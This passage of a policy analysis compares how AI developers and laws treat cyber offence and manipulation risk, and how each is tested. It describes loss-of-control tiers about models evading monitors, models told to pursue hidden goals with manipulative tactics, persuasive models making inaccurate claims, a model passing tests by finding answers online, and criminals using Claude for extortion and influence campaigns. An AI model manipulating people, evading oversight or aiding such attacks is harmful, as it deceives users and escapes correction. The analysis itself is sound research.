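Anthropic also includes cyber risk and leaves out manipulation when it addresses lawmakers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control and automated research. It argues that frontier models can now find critical software flaws at large scale, which helps defenders but raises the stakes for hospitals and the energy grid. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would legally require developers of the most capable models to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations, publish their findings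 and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). The omission of manipulation therefore looks like a settled choice about which risks are catastrophic, rather than an oversight in one document.

### How manipulation returned

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

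The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, as well as on health and safety. An attack on an election can therefore qualify even if nobody dies. This allowed the Code to include manipulation alongside cyber without evidence that manipulation could kill thousands of people, which was the hardest part of OpenAI's own test to meet.

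Google DeepMind was the first of the three developers to add the risk, about ten weeks after the Code appeared. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. They said it put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. They did not mention the Code, so any influence from it has to be inferred from the timing and the shared name.

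Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold remains in version 3.1 of its safety framework, published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches it when its interactions with people can manipulate them well enough to alter what they think and do, both "systematically and substantially", in particular high-stakes contexts. It must also be reasonable to expect these changes to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

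This definition sets three conditions. The effect has to be systematic and substantial, so an isolated success in changing someone's mind would not count. The context has to be high-stakes, so even a large effect on people's taste in films would not count. The changed beliefs or behaviour also have to lead to severe harm, a step OpenAI left out of its 2023 persuasion levels. Google DeepMind does not list the high-stakes contexts in the framework or give a number for "severe", so an outsider could not tell from the wording alone whether a given model had met the conditions.

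However, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is no more exact, so the company leaves a good deal to judgement in both domains. Version 3.1 replaces the two specific situations described in 2024 with a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

The company labels the manipulation threshold "exploratory" because it considers research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and may change the threshold substantially. The framework does not exempt exploratory thresholds from the usual procedure. If a model reaches the critical level, the company has to prepare a safety case, and a governance body must accept it before general release.

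Google DeepMind also recommends the same protection against model weight theft for offensive cyber and manipulation. In version 3.1 of its framework, it raised the recommendation to a level meant to address insiders and well-resourced criminals. It did not recommend a higher level for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI had used similar considerations in 2025, when it required harms to be instantaneous or irremediable to be included in its framework and said that persuasion needed societal solutions. Google DeepMind used them to decide how much security to recommend, and kept its threshold for manipulation.

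Microsoft followed in February 2026, adding harmful manipulation and loss of control to its framework as "tracked high-risk capabilities". In the change log, Microsoft lists this addition first and describes the revision as a one-year update following the completion of the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to strategically distort human behaviour or beliefs at scale, which is very close to the Code's wording. This is the clearest evidence that a developer added manipulation because of new rules.

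OpenAI's addition of May 2026 has an equally clear legal purpose. The company designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, and the document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code calls for. It covers the same four risks as the Code. Its harmful manipulation category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, the political harms that had dominated OpenAI's old persuasion category. OpenAI did not restore these harms to its Preparedness Framework, where it still decides for itself which risks are the most serious.

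GovAI notes that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for the laws in California and New York. On manipulation, lawmakers mostly influenced developers instead. European rules required developers to consider the risk, which most had left out, and at least two then added it to documents they wrote with those rules in mind.

### Levels for cyber and research plans for manipulation

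OpenAI divides cyber offence into three tiers in the 2026 document. A model in the first tier offers no more than public sources do, or gives technical help with known methods of attack. The second and third tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adds examples to each, such as using automation to increase the volume of existing attacks for the second tier and a campaign that the model itself directs for the third.

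OpenAI's document covers harmful manipulation in a short paragraph. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that "this risk tier" is subject to further research, although the paragraph doesn't describe a tier. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation.

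The newness of the field does not explain the gap well. OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially, but it still wrote three tiers with examples. For instance, a model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, and one in the third is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI could have published an equally provisional scale for manipulation, especially since it had already written four persuasion levels in 2023.

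OpenAI's other reason is that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations". It means safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring accounts after release, rather than testing the model beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts, coordination and access to an audience. A test of the model's writing would reveal little about any of these, and investigators who can see a group of accounts working together have better evidence.

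But elsewhere in the document, OpenAI combines monitoring with testing. It lists post-deployment monitoring among its general safeguards for every systemic risk, and it still tests models for cyber capability before release. A capability test would show OpenAI's investigators how much harm a campaign could do if they missed it. Monitoring begins only after people have access to the model, so it cannot support a decision to delay the release.

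Part of the disagreement comes from what each company means by manipulation. OpenAI's definition centres on campaigns, in which an operator uses the model to influence other people. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns what happens over the course of interactions with the model, including a chatbot changing the beliefs of the person talking to it. Watching for coordinated accounts is a natural response to campaigns, but it is much less suited to persuasive chatbots, because millions of ordinary conversations may not look like a campaign. OpenAI's case for having no manipulation tier is therefore weaker if the risk includes chatbots that persuade their own users.

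Microsoft's framework has a similar gap. For offensive cyber operations it describes four levels:

- **Low:** the model helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.
- **Medium:** it makes a low-skilled person better at simple phishing, spoofing or social engineering by automating parts of the work.
- **High:** it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive or destructive attack, for example by discovering new chains of exploits.
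- **Critical:** it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets.

Microsoft requires further review and safeguards before deploying a model rated High or Critical, and promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. For harmful manipulation, it says only that it is researching how to evaluate models before deployment and how to decide what risk is acceptable. It uses nearly the same two sentences for loss of control. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft did not single out manipulation among its newly added risks.

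Manipulation is also hard to fit into Microsoft's screening process. Microsoft first checks its most advanced models for general abilities that tend to precede dangerous ones: reasoning, science and mathematics, long-context work, spatial understanding, autonomy and software engineering. None of these tests measures influence over people, so a model that became much more persuasive but improved little elsewhere might not trigger a deeper assessment. This may be a minor problem, because models often improve at many things together and Microsoft plans to move towards more direct tests.

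Microsoft also notes that persuasion risks often depend on the particular product and how people interact with it. It partly addresses these risks by prohibiting customers from using its AI services to intentionally misinform people or manipulate their behaviour. It says in the introduction that risks heavily shaped by how and where people use a model belong in its wider governance programme, not this framework. That description would exclude much manipulation from the framework, which again suggests that Microsoft included manipulation because of the Code.

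### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The Californian law, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Its definition has two parts. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

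- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second condition excludes most manipulation, however much harm it does. If a propagandist used a model to incite a riot in which 60 people died, the deaths would meet the first condition, but persuading people to riot is not on the list. Fraud is a narrow exception, because the law counts theft by false pretences. A model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion on its own initiative might qualify if the losses arose from a single incident, though it would qualify because of the theft rather than the persuasion.

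California's law lists cyberattacks, but only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The High threshold in OpenAI's framework can also cover a model that makes a human hacker much more effective.

The contrast with Europe helps explain why the companies' newer documents differ. The four risks in Anthropic's compliance framework largely follow the Californian list and do not include manipulation. OpenAI had to satisfy both sets of rules in one document. It took harmful manipulation from the Code and reproduced the Californian list of crimes almost word for word under loss of control.

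### OpenAI's lower bar for harm

OpenAI also adopted California's numbers. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it says systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The threshold for deaths is at least twenty times lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower.

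This partly tests whether OpenAI removed persuasion because its harms were not severe enough. Some harms from manipulation that fell far short of the 2025 bar, such as a massacre in one town after online incitement, could plausibly meet this lower one. If severity had been the only obstacle, lowering the bar this far should have removed it, but OpenAI still set no manipulation tier. The reasons OpenAI gave in 2026, that the field was immature and that it preferred monitoring, also do not concern severity.

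The test is inconclusive because OpenAI took the lower bar from a law. OpenAI says its own approach to the most serious risks remains in the Preparedness Framework, where it kept the higher bar. It may still believe manipulation is too unlikely to cause severe harm to justify writing and defending a scale for it, and may have listed it in the newer document only because European rules require it.

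Manipulation may also fail the lower bar because of the kind of harm it causes. An influence operation can run for months across thousands of posts, so there may be no single incident that caused 50 deaths, and a stolen election is not a loss of property. OpenAI wrote that systemic risk "includes" harms above the Californian figures, so it did not strictly limit the term to those harms, but the figures give little guidance on how bad an attack on democratic processes would have to be to count.

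Finally, OpenAI may have thought that manipulation was both rarely severe and hard to measure, in which case removing the first problem would still leave the second. The missing tier is good evidence that low severity was not the only obstacle in 2026, but it may still have been the main reason OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025.

Google DeepMind's threshold is stronger evidence that a framework can set a high standard of harm and still include manipulation. The threshold requires harm at severe scale, as the company's cyber threshold does. The company lowered the standard to "significant" harm when it introduced an earlier warning level for CBRN in version 3.1, but it did not do so for manipulation. Since it gives no figure for "severe", its standard may be lower than OpenAI's.

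## How hacking and persuasion are tested

A practical explanation for OpenAI's choice is that hacking is much easier to verify than persuasion. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a system. To learn whether a model has changed people's minds, researchers have to recruit people, ask what they think, let them talk to the model and ask again.

A safety framework needs tests that can score an ability and whose scores help predict the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's measurability criterion, adopted in 2025, covers both requirements. Hacking tests score ability much better than persuasion tests do. They also predict harm better, but their exact scores make them look more reliable at this than they are.

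### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions. The organiser builds a system with a deliberate flaw and hides a string of text, the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting the flaw. In a typical web task, the player attacks a vulnerable application over a network, runs code on the virtual machine hosting it and reads the flag. Other tasks give the player a program to take apart or an encrypted flag to decipher. A program scores each attempt by comparing the player's answer with the flag.

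OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published while the beta framework was in effect, describes how the company ran these tasks. OpenAI gave o3-mini, a small reasoning model, a version of Linux with hacking tools and up to 60 rounds to use them in each attempt. The test set had more than a hundred challenges at high-school, college and professional level. The college and professional challenges required at least two steps and couldn't be solved by copying from a textbook. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3-mini solved 61% at high-school level and 21% at each of the other two levels.

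Even an exact score depends on how the testers set up the task. OpenAI's *deep research system card* reports that a model that could browse the web solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each, but only 29.6% when given one.

Some of those successes came from looking up the answer rather than hacking. The challenges were public, and the model had found online write-ups that contained crucial steps or the flag itself. The automatic scoring could not distinguish these successes from hacking, because the flag was correct either way. When OpenAI excluded these attempts, the single-attempt success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional challenges and from 56.8% to 39% on college ones. Browsing then gave the model no clear advantage over working offline.

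OpenAI also warned that these tasks don't represent real operations. The player knows that a vulnerability exists, gets a hint about how to approach it and risks nothing by failing. A real attacker has to find the important weaknesses among many unimportant ones, combine several of them and avoid the defences. OpenAI said it would build a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model could attempt a whole operation.

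### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already uses such ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them.

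The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. The model then works alone, moving between machines and sections of the network, until it finishes or reaches its limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The score is the number of steps it completes, so the testers can see how far it got even if it fails.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

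A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

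The earlier version had failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts. AISI could see this, so it did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Persuasion experiments rarely show so clearly what went wrong.

### The weaknesses of hacking tests

These tests are becoming too easy for models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

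AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newest models have made the estimate much less certain, because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps low so that it can still compare models. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length.

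A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model is above it. OpenAI needs to know both, because its framework has a Critical threshold above High.

A bigger problem is that nobody defends AISI's ranges during an attack. The ranges also lack much of the security software that companies often have, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. But OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly concern hardened targets, and a model that finished The Last Ones every time could still fail against those.

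So people can agree that a model scored high and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines one such disagreement. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The benchmarks alone couldn't show whether Anthropic's alarm was justified.

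These faults are serious, but testers know how to fix many of them. They can write new challenges and keep the solutions off the internet, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

### OpenAI's former persuasion tests

OpenAI also ran persuasion tests on o3-mini, alongside the hacking challenges. One of them, ChangeMyView, takes its name and material from a Reddit forum with four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI compared the model's replies with those of human users. According to AINews' *OpenAI’s AI Models Are Now More Persuasive Than Most Reddit Users*, o3-mini was more persuasive than 82% of randomly selected human replies. The system card, as quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion*, places GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini within the "top 80–90th percentile of humans". OpenAI saw no clear superhuman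 performance. In another test, it compared short political texts by its models with texts by people.

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are games between the model being tested and GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model tries to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a particular keyword. OpenAI described MakeMePay as a test of manipulation and MakeMeSay as a test of social engineering.

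Scoring either game requires no judgement. GPT-4o either donates or doesn't, and a program can search the conversation for the keyword. OpenAI therefore already had persuasion tests that were about as easy to verify as a capture-the-flag task.

The target in these games is GPT-4o, which is a poor substitute for a human donor because it has no savings to lose and no relatives to warn it. A model could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-4o that no person shares, or do badly at the game and still be good at persuading people. By contrast, a hacking challenge can use a real web server, and an attack that works on it would also work on another server with the same flaw.

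ChangeMyView is more realistic, but its percentile score ranks the model among forum users without measuring how far anyone's opinion moved, and it can't rise above 100. Outranking every user also would not show that a model matched the beta framework's "country-wide change agent".

Overall, OpenAI found that o3-mini had human-level persuasion capabilities but did not outperform top human writers. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under version 2 of the framework, omits the persuasion category. OpenAI had already run persuasion tests on several models by then, so a lack of tests does not explain why it dropped the category.

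### Experiments on people

Randomised experiments solve the problem of the artificial target by testing models on people. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, randomly assign them to talk to a persuasive model or join a control group, and then ask again. Answers drift a little between any two questionnaires, so the researchers count only the difference between the two groups as the model's effect.

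Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale and then talked to a model that argued for a set position. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Some of the researchers worked at AISI, so the institute has helped to test both hacking and persuasion.

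The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more effective than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The experiments were precise enough to show what makes a model more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, supposedly the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which suggests that later stages of training can matter more than size. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

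Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models as persuasive as possible. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared to 16% on average.

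A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026 and since revised), compared models with skilled human persuaders. It reported four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. In the first three experiments, they discussed British policy issues. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

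| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models beat every group. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an individual estimated effect above the models' average. Coaching, which let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, brought no statistically significant improvement.

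The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, also predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

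The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who answered again about the policy issues, usually about ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The researchers had registered the original experiments in advance but not this follow-up, though it covers a much longer period than the one-month check in the 2025 study.

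Google DeepMind's researchers tested manipulation, defined more narrowly as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

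The researchers recorded actions as well as opinions. After a policy discussion, for example, participants could agree to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to support a cause. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome among participants given a model with the odds among those given the cards. They cannot be compared directly with the point shifts in the other studies. Gemini had its strongest effects on investment decisions and its weakest on health. On one health measure, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards. The results for India differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

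The researchers measured these effects in the same session. They then debriefed participants and revealed the deceptions, so it would have made little sense to ask months later whether participants still preferred an invented investment fund.

Counting manipulative tactics automatically is no substitute for experiments on people. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count these tactics. In the policy discussions, the model being tested used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so and in 8.8% when not. But the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion.

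### Thousands of people or ten runs

The size of a persuasion experiment depends on how small an effect the researchers need to detect. Suppose that answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,450

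1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With a control group, the experiment needs about 4,900 people.

The number of people a study needs falls with the square of the effect it is trying to detect. A 10-point effect, which is typical of the leading models in the 2025 study, needs only about 100 people per group, so a fairly small study can show that a model persuades people at all. Comparing one model with the next takes more people. Detecting the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 800 per group, and detecting the 1.9 points that remained after ten months would take about 2,700. Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for each person's first answer. If the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls by nearly two-thirds.

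Ten attempts at a cyber range need no participants, but they give an imprecise result. Using Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap so much that the success counts alone do not establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better than the older one. To distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with the same 80% power, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version, which it could get by paying for more computing time.

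A single success is much stronger evidence in a hacking test than in a persuasion test. A model that takes over the test network once has shown that it can, and an attacker may be able to try again after a failure. One participant changing their mind is very weak evidence that the model persuaded them, since people in the control group sometimes change theirs too.

Time is a bigger obstacle to testing persuasion than money. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 20 minutes from each of 4,900 people would cost just under £20,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, although a single one prepared in advance could be much quicker. In the framework that dropped persuasion, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep pace. Automated hacking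 tests fit that schedule much better than experiments on people.

### From a score to severe harm

A large effect in a persuasion experiment falls far short of severe harm. Participants in the 2026 study chose to take part and were paid. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also note that mass persuasion can depend more on how many people see a message than on how persuasive it is. The donations were real but capped at £1.

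To predict severe harm from persuasion, a developer would have to know how many people the model would reach, how often they would talk to it, what else they would hear and what would make them act. Most of this depends on the world outside the model, so the developer could not learn it even from a perfect measurement of the model's persuasiveness before release.

The experiments could also understate the danger. They mostly measure the effect of one conversation on an issue, but a person may talk to a chatbot every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. If the effects build up, the decline to 1.9 points will be much less reassuring.

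More money would not remove the ethical limit on these experiments. No ethics board would let a company test whether its model can talk a thousand patients out of an effective cancer treatment. Akbulut and colleagues used small sums and invented products because, they write, researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm to participants. In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

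Hacking tests have no such limit. Testers can let a model wreck a copy of a hospital's network because no patients depend on it. An attack that works on an exact copy of a system should also work on the original, unless a defender steps in. Testers have no equivalent copy of an electorate. This seems to be the most important difference between the two kinds of test, and it would remain even if persuasion experiments were instant and free.

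Cyber tests still don't measure every step between a model's hacking skills and severe harm. The damage from a real attack depends on backups, how quickly the victim reacts and what the attacker wants. But there are fewer steps than with persuasion, and testers can reproduce more of them. The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that models can hack real systems as well as simulated ones.

### How far verifiability explains the difference

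The difficulty of verifying persuasive ability explains fairly well why persuasion could not become a Tracked Category in April 2025. OpenAI's easily scored tests used another model as the target, and its comparison with Reddit users produced a ranking that had no clear connection to severe harm. The large political study was not published until July. The cyber tests were also imperfect, but OpenAI knew what was wrong with them and how to build better ones.

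Poor tests are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework altogether. OpenAI made nuclear risks a Research Category even though it could not test for them properly, so poor tests alone did not prevent it from doing the same with persuasion.

By 2026, the difficulty of scoring persuasion had become a poor reason for having no manipulation threshold. Independent teams had measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people, and King says Google DeepMind's experiments are the foundation of the company's tests for harmful manipulation in its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison with debaters and canvassers also supplied a measured human standard, which the beta framework had lacked. OpenAI could have written a provisional level for models that reliably persuade people in conversation better than professionals do.

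But OpenAI would have had a good reason to hesitate over that level. The models in the 2026 study, including its own GPT-5.4, would already have reached it, and nobody has shown that this ability leads to deaths or losses on the scale OpenAI's framework requires. OpenAI could have tested for that level accurately, but the lack of a demonstrated link to severe harm explains more of the difference between cyber and persuasion than any difficulty in scoring them.

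## Identifiable attackers and documented misuse

In cyber threat models, a criminal or a spy usually breaks into a particular organisation, which then loses money, data or the use of its machines. The attacker and victim are harder to identify in persuasion, which may be one reason OpenAI kept cyber in its safety framework and removed persuasion. Criminals and governments have misused models for both hacking and persuasion, and developers have published about as much on each. If misuse was another reason for OpenAI's decision, the difference would have to be in the damage done.

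### A criminal group extorts a hospital

Suppose a gang wants a ransom from a hospital, which cannot treat patients for long without its computers. The gang has to break into the network, take control of it, copy the valuable data and frighten the hospital into paying. Each stage used to take skilled people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes criminals who used the company's Claude models to do much of this work. They include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. The ransom example in the table comes from an earlier extortion spree, which Particle News' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude* summarises.

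| Stage | What usually holds the gang back | What criminals using Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Finding a working password or access key | One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for keys |
| Taking control | Understanding an unfamiliar network | Operators went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
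| Copying the data | Hours of skilled work on each victim | AI agents did nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens for more than 40 corporate cloud accounts, which took about 34 hours |
| Demanding the ransom | Knowing what the victim can pay | The attacker had Claude analyse stolen financial records to set the sum and write the ransom note |

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the data into money. Anthropic concludes that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the likely payoff about the same, so criminals can profit from victims who used to be too much trouble. An attack is worthwhile when

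probability of payment × ransom > cost of the attack

Suppose that one victim in ten pays and that the ransom is $75,000, roughly the lowest demand in the extortion spree. The gang can then expect $7,500 per victim. If the skilled labour for each attack costs $20,000, the gang loses money. If a model cuts that cost to $2,000, the gang makes an average of $5,500 per attack. The payment rate and labour costs are hypothetical, but the example shows how the number of attacks could rise sharply without any new kind of attack. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is about bottlenecks of this sort.

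The loss is also fairly easy to record. The hospital knows when its systems failed, which operations it cancelled and what the recovery cost. If the attacker let a model run commands on the hospital's network, the model's developer may also have a record of the attack.

One hospital's losses would still be far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. To reach it, the gang would have to disable a great many hospitals at once, perhaps through a supplier they all use. A ShinyHunters affiliate used the same route when it breached one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, though stealing data from 200 organisations is much less dangerous than shutting down 200 hospitals.

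### A covert campaign before an election

Suppose a government secretly hires a marketing firm to help a friendly party win an election abroad. The firm writes stories and spreads them through fake news sites and fake accounts. Some voters who see the stories change their vote, and the friendly party wins.

A model can save a firm a lot of labour in the early stages of an influence operation. Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network used Claude to write and rewrite political news and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. Anthropic linked another operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. That operation used Claude to build a platform that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and ran about a thousand fake accounts.

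Both operations had identifiable attackers. Anthropic named the companies, but it identified several of the hackers in the same report only by their online handles. Persuasion, like cyber, can therefore have identifiable attackers. The bigger difference between the two is how easily an outsider can identify the offence, the victim and the loss.

The offence is hard to identify because lawful campaigns also hire agencies, study census data, aim messages at particular groups and repeat slogans. In Kenya, an operator had Claude produce political posts in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous public comment. Anthropic found that the operator had used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands.

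Such an influence operation differs from ordinary advertising mostly in its use of concealment, such as invented people, false bylines and a hidden sponsor. Criminal hacking can also look like legitimate work, since professional testers break into systems with the same tools, but the problem is milder because testers have the owner's permission. Permission can't be used to identify legitimate persuasion in the same way, because a campaigner doesn't need it to try to change a voter's mind.

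The harm is also spread thinly. In an election with a million voters, a covert campaign that reached 50,000 people and persuaded one in a hundred of them to switch sides would move 500 votes, or 0.05% of the total, and change the margin between the candidates by 1,000 votes. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, roughly sixty times the share of votes moved. The campaign could decide a very close election, and it would be almost impossible to prove that it had.

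Even with proof, investigators would have to separate the model's contribution from everything else. The firm could have hired writers, and the voters might have changed their minds anyway. Separating these causes is especially difficult when an operation joins a real argument. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI banned China-linked accounts that had been amplifying anger Americans already felt about the electricity that data centres use.

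Some influence operations come closer to causing physical harm. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who ran the daily output of a pro-Russian radio station asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The victims would have been identifiable and might have died. But the danger came from a false accusation reaching the security forces, and a model does not need to be especially persuasive to write one.

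### Fraud

Fraud involves a clear criminal, as in the hospital case, and relies on persuasion, as in the election case. A scammer talks someone into sending money, and both the victim and the loss are easy to identify.

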